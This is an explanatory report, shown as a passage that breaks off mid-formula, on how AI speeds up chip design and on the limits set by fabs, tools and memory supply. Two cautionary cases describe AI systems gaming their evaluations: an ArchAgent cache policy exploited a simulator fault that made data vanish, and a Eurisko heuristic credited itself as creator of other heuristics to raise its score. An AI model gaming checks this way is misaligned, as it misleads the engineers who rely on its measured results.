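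Public figures on whole projects are scarce, and the recent ones come from people with something to sell. Sequoia Capital is an investor in Ricursive Intelligence, a chip design start-up. In Sequoia's podcast *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, the founders say that a custom chip takes hundreds or thousands of in-house experts. According to the podcast's summary, designing a chip usually costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes years. These figures are for large AI chips, so they don't show that the ITRS's much smaller chip of 2011 would now cost ten times as much to design.

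### Machine learning inside the tools

One of the two main ways EDA companies use machine learning is for prediction. Engineers can't measure the congestion in a layout exactly until the routing program has run, which may take hours. A model trained on earlier layouts can estimate congestion from the placement alone, so the software can discard bad placements early.

Software also automates the search for good design settings. A design flow has many settings, such as how tightly to pack the gates and how hard to optimise for speed at the expense of power. Engineers used to try a few combinations and adjust them by experience. Synopsys, one of the largest EDA companies, sells a program called DSO.ai that does this by reinforcement learning. It tries a combination of settings, runs the tools, scores the result for power, speed and area, and learns from the scores which combination to try next.

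Synopsys reports more than 100 production tape-outs with DSO.ai, productivity gains of more than three times and power savings of up to 25%, according to Tom's Hardware. These figures come from the vendor, and the 25% is a best case. Faster layout tuning also speeds up only part of a chip project. If tuning takes a fifth of the project's time, tripling its speed makes the whole project only about 15% faster.

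Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* explains that this first generation of AI tools worked on designs and goals that engineers had already defined. Engineers still configured the flow, read the reports and decided what to try next. Newer systems, built on language models, can write RTL, run several tools in sequence, diagnose a failure and try again. Markov expects AI to help a good deal in this supervisory role, for example by deciding that a run will fail and should start over. Engineers also often describe a chip's power wiring in plain language. Markov says that converting the description into a form a tool can use took a couple of days, but with AI it takes a couple of hours, plus the time to check the output.

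### How AlphaChip places macros

The best-known use of machine learning in chip design is AlphaChip, a floorplanning system that Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described in *Nature* in 2021. It treats floorplanning as a game in which each move places one macro. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced floorplans as good as or better than those of human experts.

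The software first divides the block into a grid and groups the small gates into clusters. At each turn, the state of the game is the circuit's connections, the positions of the macros already placed and the next macro to place. The action is to choose a grid cell for that macro. With 100 macros and 900 cells, there are roughly 10²⁹³ possible arrangements before the software rules out overlaps, so it can't try them all.

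The reward comes only at the end. Once every macro has a place, a simpler program positions the clusters of gates, and the software computes

R = −(W + λD + γC)

where W is an estimate of the total length of wire, D measures how crowded the components are and C measures the congestion of the wires. The weights λ and γ determine how much crowding and congestion count relative to wire. Training adjusts a neural network so that choices which led to high rewards become more likely.

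The formula only approximates what engineers want, because fully measuring power and speed would take too long to repeat thousands of times. Goldie recalls in the Sequoia Capital podcast that the team first optimised a simple measure of wire length common in academic papers. Google's chip engineers were "kind of angry", since they cared about routed wires, congestion, timing and power. One of them then wrote a fast way to estimate congestion. People therefore had to work out what made a good layout, even though AlphaChip found the layouts itself.

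The designers' main claim for AlphaChip is that it transfers what it learns from one block to another. It trains on other blocks before it places a new one (20 of them in the main experiments in *Nature*), whereas an ordinary placement program starts each problem from scratch. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on an open-source processor called Ariane, a version without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained version produced in six. Pre-training on more blocks also gave better layouts.

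Google used AlphaChip's layouts in its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which it trains and runs AI. It used 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. A person or small team is responsible for each of a TPU's dozens of blocks. These engineers made their own layouts with commercial tools, compared them with AlphaChip's and chose which to use. Goldie says the researchers showed them new data every week for a couple of years before the engineers trusted the system.

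### The dispute over AlphaChip

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues have tested the method twice (*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023), and both times found that it did worse than both human experts and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s. Annealing makes small random changes to a layout and keeps the ones that help. To avoid getting stuck early, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, but less often as the run goes on.

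In 2024, Goldie and colleagues replied to the first round of tests. They argued that the critics had skipped pre-training, which removed AlphaChip's main advantage. They said the critics had also collected experience with 26 parallel processes instead of 512, used 8 graphics processors instead of 16 and stopped some training runs before the results settled. The test chips used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, much older than the ones AlphaChip was built for. The reply also reported a blind comparison inside Google from 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. Outsiders can't check that comparison, because vendors' licences forbid publishing such results. *Nature* also investigated the complaints and, in September 2024, published an addendum instead of a correction.

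The second round of tests, with results updated to late 2025, dealt with most of these objections. Cheng and colleagues used the pre-trained version that Google had released in 2024 and also did their own pre-training. They added 7-nanometre designs, used 256 collecting processes and trained for twice as long. They then ran the layouts through a commercial tool to measure final power, speed and area. Annealing and human experts still did better, with less computing power. The critics had also improved their annealing program. The new version scored up to 26% better than the earlier one in the same time and on a quarter of the hardware.

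Both sides have interests in the outcome. Kahng was the senior author of the academic placement program that AlphaChip originally claimed to beat. Markov, another prominent critic, has worked for Synopsys, and AlphaChip's creators have since founded a company based on that work. The critics have the better public evidence, because others can rerun their tests, while Google had not released all of its code and data as of November 2025. But the tests don't cover Google's own TPU blocks. Google's engineers chose to use AlphaChip's layouts for those blocks and were responsible for the result. Their choice shows that AlphaChip beat the other layouts they had available, which is easier than beating the best annealing program.

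The dispute partly supports and partly weakens the premise that AI adds little to routine design. If annealing is better, a technique four decades old already does what AI was supposed to add. But human experts also beat AlphaChip in the same tests, so in the 2020s skilled people could still contribute to a step that sounds like pure computation. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) starts from the same observation and proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts, because fixed scoring formulas leave out much of what experts consider, such as how power reaches each part of the chip.

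### Optimising a whole chip at once

Goldie and Mirhoseini left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which launched in December 2025. By October 2026 it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. Its name refers to recursive self-improvement.

Ricursive says its software optimises an entire chip together and finds wavy patterns that engineers would not have drawn, Infobae reported in October 2026. Engineers divide a large chip into blocks because no team could handle it all at once, and they set early where wires cross between blocks. The best layout for each block, given those crossings, may not produce the best layout for the whole chip. The founders promised more details later and gave no production dates.

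AlphaChip arranged some macros in curves and rings, whereas engineers tend to line them up around the edge. In the podcast, Goldie said that curves can shorten the wires, which saves power and helps with timing. She said people avoided curved layouts because these felt risky and were more complicated than they wanted to take on. The software's advantage here may therefore be its ability to work through and test a messy layout, rather than greater imagination. Jed Harris had described something similar at Intel, where designers didn't pursue unusual ideas because testing them cost too much.

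The start-up's claim for whole chips is plausible, but the company has not yet published measurements to support it. Ricursive Intelligence (2025) announced a platform for every stage of chip design, but Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* describes a product that begins after specification, architecture, RTL and verification, and covers synthesis through to the final checks. If verification takes half of a project's time and the product doesn't automate it, even instant layout could at most double the project's speed.

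### How well the premise holds

The premise about routine work is correct for implementation. By 2008, when serious debate about self-improvement began, programs had long been choosing the gates, placing them and drawing the wires. An early AI system doing the same work would have had to outperform specialised tools developed over decades, and AlphaChip's trouble beating simulated annealing suggests how hard that is.

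But the conclusion that AI would add little wrongly assumes that the automated part is most of the job. In the ITRS cost model, an engineer cost about $182,000 a year in 1990 and the engineer's software about $99,000. Salaries then rose faster than the price of software, so labour became a growing share of the cost of a design even as the tools improved. Companies were paying people to interpret specifications, write RTL, decide what to test and find out why tests failed. Much of this work is routine for engineers, but they still had to do it because it required reading, judgement and general knowledge, which older design software lacked and language models have to some degree.

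Vendors are now trying to automate this work. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* reports the start-up's claim that its system can go from a specification to verified RTL, with engineers choosing among the architectures it has evaluated. OpenAI also used AI to help verify its Jalapeño chip. Cognichip's figures, like Ricursive's, come from the company itself, and the low rate of first-silicon success is a reason to ask how good the AI's checks are before trusting them.

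If such systems work, they could make chip design much faster. Goldie speaks of designing a chip in a week instead of six months to two years, which would be 26 to 104 times as fast. Faster layout alone can't achieve that. To cut a one-year project to a week, AI would have to shorten the six months of verification to a few days, including the computer time for simulations, and speed up every other step by a similar factor.

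## Whether AI can invent chip architectures

Faster design work speeds up AI only to the extent that better designs make better chips. If most of the progress in AI chips came from smaller transistors, further progress would still depend on factories learning to make them smaller, even if an AI system could design a chip in a week. Nvidia's chips are the best-documented case, because Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, has repeatedly broken their improvement down into factors.

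### Where the gains in AI chips came from

Dally's slides for *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (Hot Chips, 2023) compare Nvidia's K20X, from 2012, with the H100, from a decade later. Peak speed at running neural networks rose from 3.94 to 4,000 trillion operations per second. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion. Because the factors multiply, the last column below compares their logarithms.

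| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share of the gain to the B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 30% |
| Process technology | 2.5 | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| A second die | – | 2 | 8% |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000 | 4,800 | 100% |
| Ratio of the peak speeds | 1,015 | 5,076 | |

Dally explained the two largest factors in a talk in Singapore, part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The energy needed to multiply two numbers grows with the square of their length, because every bit of one must be multiplied by every bit of the other. Going from 32 bits to 16 therefore cuts the energy by about a factor of four, and going to 8 cuts it by another factor of four. Dally's slides count the last step, to 4 bits, as only a factor of two.

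Complex instructions save energy differently, by spreading a fixed overhead over more operations. For each instruction, the chip uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode the instruction and load the numbers. An ordinary multiply-add then uses 1.5 picojoules for two arithmetic operations, while an instruction that multiplies small matrices uses 110 picojoules for 128. The total energy per operation falls from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of about 14, which is reasonably close to the 12.5 in the table.

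The other design factor, sparsity, means skipping multiplications by zero. The second die is simply more silicon.

These are peak speeds, and a 4-bit operation is worth less than a 32-bit one and is useful only because neural networks tolerate the loss of precision. Dally's slides also list a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency, which implies that the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X.

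The factor of 3 for process technology is probably too low for the argument about self-improvement. Dally measured it by performance per watt, but smaller transistors also let designers put more units on a chip. Computer Architecture Today describes a stricter method, which attributes gains from the number, speed and efficiency of transistors to the process, and only the remainder to design. The K20X has 7.1 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion, about 29 times as many. Dividing the total gain by 29 leaves a factor of about 173 for design. Design then accounts for roughly 60% of the progress instead of 79%, and for less if faster clocks also count as process gains.

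Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) warned in *The Accelerator Wall* that the two sources of progress depend on each other. Designers specialise a chip by devoting transistors to a particular task, so if transistor counts stop growing, the gains from specialisation should shrink too. *Area bloating and the future of specialization* (2026) also attributes the past decade's opportunities to spare transistors, which designers had because transistors kept getting denser while their voltage stopped falling.

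Nvidia had not reached that limit by 2026. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that each die in Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, reaches 17.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, not counting sparsity. A B200 die reaches 5 quadrillion on the same measure, so each die became 3.5 times as fast without using fewer bits per number. Part of the gain came from raising the power of a two-die package from about 1,200 watts to between 1,800 and 2,300, so performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

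By Dally's figures, process technology alone would have doubled performance every seven or eight years, while all the factors together doubled it about once a year. The premise that better hardware needs new processes and new architectures is therefore right about architectures but, for this period, somewhat overstates the need for new processes. Dally also estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grew about 10 million times, and he attributes a factor of 5,000 to faster chips and a factor of 2,000 to running many of them in parallel.

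### A test for invention

Whether AI can supply new designs depends on what counts as new. Sparsity is a good example of a real invention. In 2015, Dally and a colleague showed that a neural network can lose most of its connections without becoming less accurate. Chips could not benefit from this because the remaining connections formed an irregular pattern and the hardware needs a regular one. Dally spent four or five years on the problem and published several designs that he now describes as bad ideas. The solution that worked changes the network to suit the chip by requiring that at least two of every four connections be zero.

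Nobody could have found this by adjusting the size of the memories or the number of multipliers in an existing chip. By contrast, designers could already vary the length of the numbers, and Dally calls the move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers "really easy".

This suggests a test in which people record, before an AI system starts its search, the parts and designs they gave it and the settings it may vary. The result is creative if no combination of those settings produces it and it still works under a check that the search could not influence. A result that fails the test may still be the best design anyone has found among the options people defined. AlphaChip's curved floorplans, for instance, fail because each is a choice of grid cells, however odd it looks to an engineer.

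For AI that writes code, the useful comparison is with the designs that people supplied and the constants in them. If the comparison were with the space of possible programs, nothing could pass the test, because every program already belongs to that space. A system that reinvents something it was never given also passes, because it has shown the ability in question.

### Eurisko

The precedent is Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford around 1980. It searched for good designs using heuristics, or rules of thumb. Because it stored the heuristics in the same form as the designs, it could also modify its heuristics and write new ones.

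In 1981, Lenat used Eurisko to prepare for the national tournament of a game in which players design fleets of spaceships under a long, complicated rulebook. Its fleet of many small, slow ships won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. Lenat also applied the program to three-dimensional circuits, where it proposed some novel devices.

The winning fleet fails the test because it was a combination, though a surprising one, of parts fixed by the rulebook. The new heuristics come closer to passing, since Lenat had not supplied them. But he regularly reviewed the program's output and removed the rules he thought were bad, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory. One heuristic earned a high score by adding its own name to the list of creators of other successful heuristics, which is a good reason for the test to require an independent check. Eurisko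 did not go on improving itself. Lenat decided that such programs lacked general knowledge and turned to building a database of common sense.

### Jalapeño

OpenAI worked with the chip company Broadcom to design Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. AI helped with its arithmetic circuits. Tom's Hardware reports improvements over human baselines of 56% for a multiplier of 16-bit numbers, 21% for a block that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers, and 10% for a 32-bit accumulator, which keeps running totals. The matrix units became 10% smaller and the vector units 8% smaller.

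The baselines are hard to judge. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the 56% as a gain in power, performance and area, but does not say how OpenAI combined these three quantities, which engineers trade against one another. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI did not specify the exact test conditions, and that the AI-assisted blocks beat the "initial blocks" on timing and power. A first version is easier to beat than a circuit that experts have spent months refining.

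The gains are also small compared with those in Dally's list. Shrinking a matrix unit by 10% lets designers fit about 11% more units into the same space, whereas matrix instructions brought a 12.5-fold gain. OpenAI has not described any new mechanism in these circuits. On the public evidence, they are better implementations of functions that engineers had specified, so they fail the test.

People set Jalapeño's architecture, and it seems to be a good one. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, consider Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. They still found Jalapeño ahead per megawatt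 and about level on cost. To reduce the time spent waiting for data, the architects gave each group of cores fast access to its own slice of memory and added a separate network for combining results.

AI did influence the architecture indirectly. The chip relies on software to fetch data at the right moment, and writing that software is tedious and difficult for a human programmer. OpenAI's engineers could accept this because they expected AI to write it. For selected parts of one model, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Easier programming thus made a design practical that a team without AI might have rejected. Easier testing would have done the same for the unusual designs Jed Harris remembered at Intel.

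OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, while Shan and colleagues count about sixteen. The two figures start from different events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the design team |
| Late 2024 | The team has an architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | The first RTL, counting back nine months from tape-out |
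| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| First half of 2026 | The first chips run AI models in the laboratory |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes results, and a revised version with about 25% better performance per watt is in the factory |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to have the first systems in its data centres |
| 2027 | Production grows gradually, with most of the output late in the year |

According to ServeTheHome's account of OpenAI's conference talk, the nine months run from the first RTL. They exclude roughly seven earlier months in which people assembled a team and chose the architecture, which is the work considered creative in the argument for slow improvement. AI was also not the only reason the nine months went quickly. OpenAI says its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process" and also credits Broadcom's expertise, and Shan and colleagues point to a large budget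 and a very strong team.

The project takes about three and a half years from the first hiring to the bulk of production. If AI had eliminated the nine months, most of the chips would have arrived only about a fifth sooner. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* notes that OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training new models, so the chip is also only a partial example of AI improving itself.

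### ArchAgent

In a project at Google and Berkeley, AI chose more of the mechanism, though only for one component of a processor. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps data close to the processor. When it is full, a replacement policy decides what to discard, and a bad choice leaves the processor waiting for slower memory. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) had AI write new policies using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and build on the versions that score best. People supplied the simulator, the test programs, a storage limit of 48 kilobytes and descriptions of earlier policies. The search started from the code of Mockingjay, until then the best policy on the standard tests.

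ArchAgent took two days to produce a policy for the kind of programs that run in Google's data centres. The policy made the simulated processor 8.2% faster than the simple rule of discarding the data that has gone unused longest. The best human-designed policy, SHiP, made it 2.9% faster, so ArchAgent's lead was 5.3 percentage points. On SPEC 2006, a set of test programs that researchers have worked on for many years, ArchAgent took 18 days to gain a lead of 0.9%.

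The two results reflect the earlier human effort as much as the AI's ability. On SPEC 2006, existing policies already reached 90% of the best possible hit rate. Policy designers had hardly explored the data-centre programs, and Mockingjay did worse on them than the simple rule. Still, earlier winners beat their predecessors by margins similar to the 0.9% lead. Gupta and colleagues asked the creators of those policies how long the work had taken, and estimate that ArchAgent was three to five times as fast.

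The data-centre policy drops Mockingjay's main idea, which is to predict when the processor will next need each piece of data. It instead uses a method similar to SHiP's, with two changes. It labels its predictions so that different parts of a program don't overwrite each other's records, and it learns every time the processor looks for data instead of waiting until the data leaves the cache. Adjusting the constants in Mockingjay or SHiP would not produce either change, so the policy passes the test, but only narrowly, because SHiP was among the policies available for use in the prompts. Another search produced an idea similar to ones that researchers had already published, though not in combination with Mockingjay.

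One of ArchAgent's policies seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4% on SPEC 2006, but it had exploited a fault in the simulator that made some data vanish on its way to memory. The simulated processor was faster because it skipped part of its work. This trick was outside the options that human designers had provided, but it fails the second half of the test, as Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic did. People had to find the problem and check that the successful policies were practical to build.

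*ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) moved on to the harder problem of designing prefetchers, which guess what data the processor will need and fetch it in advance. A processor can have one at each of three cache levels, and a change that helps at one level can undo a gain at another. The original system made little progress when it had to design all three together, so people split up the task and had the system improve one level at a time before adjusting them jointly.

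Within two months, the new version beat the hand-designed winner of a 2026 championship by 0.3%. The lead was 2 percentage points for single-core processors with little memory bandwidth. Gains were small for multi-core processors, which took too long to simulate for the search to try many designs. Even in the single-core tests, evaluating one change could take 12 hours or more. Gonzalez and colleagues examined over 12,000 of the system's designs and found that the big advances came from structural changes that needed small refinements before they helped. Human invention often works the same way. The finding suggests that a search would miss the best ideas if it dropped every new one that didn't help at once.

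### Redwood

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, gave AI far more of the work. Two human architects wrote a high-level specification for an AI accelerator called Redwood. According to *Redwood* (2026), the company's AI system then produced everything below the specification in under two weeks, including the RTL, verification tests, formal proofs and the software to run on the chip. When the architects changed the specification, the system could verify the new version and load it onto hardware in under 48 hours. The run time of EDA tools limited how often the system could iterate on the full chip.

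Architect Labs ran Redwood on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and had not sent the design for manufacture as a chip of its own. Buntz (2026) reports in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* that the company measured the design on the FPGA at 250 megahertz and used a model to estimate how it would run on Samsung's 8-nanometre process. The estimate is 1.75 times the throughput of a small Nvidia module at about 47% less power. This is about 3.3 times the performance per watt, close to the company's figure of 3.4. Nvidia has since announced a successor with twice the module's performance.

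The verification is the most impressive part, if it holds up. Every block reached 95% coverage, a measure of how much of the design the tests exercised. But most custom chips need a redesign after the first version is manufactured, and running language models correctly on an FPGA doesn't rule out faults that would appear in manufactured silicon.

A much smaller project did send its design to a factory. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of AI agents that went from empty code repositories to a tape-out in five weeks. The design went onto a shuttle, a manufacturing run that many small projects share. Together, the two projects are strong evidence that AI can help with more than the routine work that older design software already did.

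Neither project shows that AI can invent an architecture. People wrote Redwood's specification, so the credit the AI deserves depends on how much that specification left open. According to Tom's Hardware, Architect Labs says its system can explore architectures but has not explained how. Judging by what the company has published, Redwood is the most automated case. Dally's talk suggests why automation could be valuable even without invention. He said that an engineer could write the core of a specialised chip in an afternoon, and that the hard part is the memory system, the on-chip network and everything else around it. He estimated that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years.

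### Radio chips without templates

Radio chips contain metal structures that filter, combine and match signals. At very high frequencies, the exact shape of the metal determines how the chip behaves. Engineers usually start from a small library of shapes they understand, such as coils and transmission lines, and adjust the dimensions.

In a December 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton did not use the library. They divided the surface into a grid of small squares, each either metal or empty. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares allows about 10⁷⁷ patterns. They trained a neural network on simulated examples until it could predict the behaviour of a new pattern almost instantly, and then searched for patterns with the behaviour they wanted. Princeton says the method produces designs in hours that used to take skilled engineers weeks.

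Many of the resulting shapes look random. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them, but that they can work better than conventional designs. He has also said that human designers still have to correct the AI's mistakes.

These chips look more creative than anything ArchAgent produced, but whether they pass the test depends on what counts as the given space. They pass easily if it is the engineers' library, because no coil or transmission line of any size has such a shape, but they fail if it is the grid, because every pattern is one of the 10⁷⁷ that the researchers allowed. The library seems the fairer standard for the finished shapes, since a grid fine enough to draw almost anything barely narrows the choice of shape. However, people made the decision to replace the library with a grid, which was also an invention.

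### How much improvement needs invention

ArchAgent allows a direct comparison between inventing and tuning. Gupta and colleagues took the policy that had gained 0.9% on SPEC 2006 and let the system change only 13 numbers in it, separately for each test program. In less than eight days this gained another 1.5%, more than the new mechanisms had. The comparison favors tuning, because each version ran on the program it was tuned for. But AI companies run a small number of programs on a huge number of chips, so such tuning would suit them well.

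Most of the large gains in Dally's list needed more than tuning. Matrix instructions and sparsity were both new to Nvidia's chips. Small number formats also needed new methods. To make 4-bit numbers accurate enough, Nvidia gives each group of 16 its own scale factor and cuts off extreme values at a carefully chosen point. The step from 32 bits to 16, which Dally calls really easy, accounts for only a factor of four in the 800-fold gain from design.

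Invention therefore affects how long fast improvement can last more than how soon it can start. In his 2024 slides, Dally predicts a further tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, all of which are known approaches. Efficiency had been doubling about every 14 months, so a tenfold gain would take almost four years at that pace. If AI made the whole cycle five times as fast, and factories could keep up, it would take about nine months. After that, further gains would depend on inventing new approaches.

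AI may well be able to invent some of the new architectures. ArchAgent found working mechanisms that its designers had not given it, and slow simulation limited it more visibly than any lack of ideas. The Princeton group got around slow simulation by training a neural network to predict the simulator's results. A processor running real programs is much harder to predict than a patch of metal, but a network that could do it reliably would probably do more to help AI invent chip architectures than a more imaginative language model would.

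## Manufacturing processes and factories as a limit on speed

Even if AI designs a better chip quickly, factories still have to make it in quantity. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes chip design as primarily an intellectual task and fabrication as primarily a physical one. Fabrication still involves a good deal of thinking, and AI could shorten the time engineers spend working out what to do. But engineers also spend time waiting for wafers, machines or buildings.

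### Developing a process and raising its yield

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process such as A14, build the capacity for it and bring it to high-volume production. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. That would leave about two years for development if the stages ran one after another, but they overlap, so development probably takes longer.

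A new process takes five to seven years to develop, but TSMC introduces them more often than that because it works on several at once. It began volume production with its 2-nanometre process, N2, in late 2025 and plans to start with A14 in 2028. Still, if an AI system had an idea for a new kind of transistor today, the first chips to use it would normally arrive in the 2030s.

Process engineers choose materials and transistor shapes, simulate them, make test wafers, measure the results and adjust the settings. AI could speed up the simulations. The Princeton group trained a neural network to predict a slow simulator's results for radio chips, and the same method might work for transistors. The network's predictions would be least reliable for new materials, where engineers have the fewest measurements to train it on.

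Lithography, which prints the circuit by shining light through a patterned mask, also depends on heavy computation. The light blurs very small features, so software distorts the mask's pattern in advance to compensate. In 2024 Nvidia announced that its graphics processors had made this calculation 45 to 60 times as fast in tests with TSMC, and that generative AI could double the speed again. Most of the gain therefore came from better hardware, much as Jed Harris described at Intel. But the speedup saves only days or weeks per mask in a project that lasts years.

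Choosing better experiments could save more time. In 2023, Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes chip-making equipment, described in *Nature* a game in which engineers and algorithms tuned a simulated manufacturing step and paid for every experiment. The engineers did better at the start and the algorithms at the final fine-tuning. When an expert began and an algorithm finished, they reached the target at half the cost of the expert working alone. Fewer experiments also mean less waiting. If a wafer takes four months to pass through the factory, engineers get three rounds of results a year, and halving the number of rounds they need saves as much time as making every wafer twice as fast. However, the game covered only one step, and a real process has thousands that affect one another.

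Yield analysis, the search for what makes chips fail, also requires both thinking and waiting. TSMC reported in July 2026 that a memory circuit on its internal A14 test chip had a yield of close to 90%, about two years before volume production. The process still has to work for customers' larger chips and on production machines, and the chips have to last through years of use.

In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei put the productivity gain from the company's own use of AI in its factories at 1 or 2%. This is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a company with $40 billion in quarterly revenue, but it hardly changes the pace of progress. However, the figure describes the output of existing factories, and AI could have a larger effect on the time needed to develop a new process.

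### Making and packaging the chips

A 2-nanometre wafer typically takes 120 days to make, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*. Rapidus, a new Japanese chip manufacturer, aims for 50 days, and 15 for urgent orders, by processing all wafers one at a time instead of in batches. These are only targets, since Rapidus plans to start mass production in 2027, but they suggest that the physical minimum is much less than 120 days. Wafers spend a lot of time queueing for machines or waiting for the rest of their batch, and better scheduling could reduce some of this waiting. Rushing a few wafers is easier than rushing all of them, because the urgent ones jump the queue and the others wait longer.

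More complicated chips have tended to take longer to make because they need more mask layers. *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, an older Semiconductor Engineering article, says each layer typically takes 1 to 1.5 days, or 0.8 at best. A 28-nanometre chip had 40 to 50 layers, and the industry expected 80 to 85 at 7 nanometres. Wafers also take longest when a process is new, which is when engineers most need the results.

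Increasing output after production begins adds more delay. TSMC's N2 process entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, but in the second quarter of 2026 it accounted for only 3% of the company's wafer revenue, compared with 30% for the 3-nanometre process and 33% for the 5-nanometre process.

Finished AI processors then go into a package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. t.media reports that demand for CoWoS, TSMC's main method of doing this, is growing by about 80% a year and that the company is rushing to triple its capacity. New packaging methods also need development. In April 2026, TSMC was building a pilot line for a successor to CoWoS and expected production a couple of years later.

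### Factories, machines and power

Chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days to go from groundbreaking to production, according to Center for Security and Emerging Technology research on 635 factories, cited by TrendForce. The average was 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. By the 2010s, the American average had risen to 918 days, while Taiwan's was 642 (Tom's Hardware, *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*).

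TrendForce's *Building a Fab in the U.S. Reportedly Costs Double* (2025) quotes an executive of Exyte, which designs and builds chip factories, as saying that building one takes twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan. Concrete cures equally fast in both places, so much of this gap must have other causes. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* recommends more regulatory support to get American factories finished on time. AI might prepare a permit application in a day, but an agency would still have to approve it.

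A chip factory can take more than a year to start volume production after construction ends. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona factory by April 2026, but volume production will begin only in the second half of 2027, because the company first has to install and test the machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most complex of these machines, which print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. SemiAnalysis estimated that a factory with ten EUV machines, at $150 million each, could make only about 15,000 3-nanometre wafers a month, because each wafer needs 30 to 35 exposures. At that rate, 90,000 wafers a month would take 60 machines. How fast a chip maker can expand therefore depends on how fast ASML and its suppliers of lenses and lasers can expand.

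TSMC told investors in July that it foresaw no equipment bottleneck because it orders well in advance. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) reports that by September the company's forecast of the equipment it would need had nearly doubled within six months, and that a TSMC senior vice president described the suppliers as unprepared.

Chips also need powered data centres. Wei said in January that cloud companies had told him they began planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's wafers were the bottleneck. Planning ahead lets the delays for power and chips overlap, but only if companies foresee how much power they will need. In November, the International Energy Agency named grid connection delays as one limit on data centre growth, along with shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In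 Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*).

### The memory shortage of 2026

The shortage of memory chips shows how the hardware limit works. In *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"*, Thubron describes shortages of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), ordinary working memory and storage chips that have raised the prices of products from graphics cards to laptops. Memory makers would profit from selling more at these prices, but they cannot quickly produce more without new factories, which take years to build.

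The shortage has not stopped the growth of AI, because AI companies have outbid other buyers. According to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and orders already committed to AI take up about half of the available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December). IDC expects shipments of phones and PCs each to fall by about 14% in 2026. Diverting chips from other products has let AI grow quickly despite the limit, but if AI already uses half of the world's memory production, taking the rest could at most double its supply.

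Forecasting errors also account for some of the shortage. Today's capacity reflects what manufacturers expected two or three years ago, when few of them foresaw this much demand. Better forecasts now would help only with future shortages.

### The research effort behind Moore's Law

The same processes have also become harder to improve. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to sustain Moore's Law. They define research productivity as

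research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

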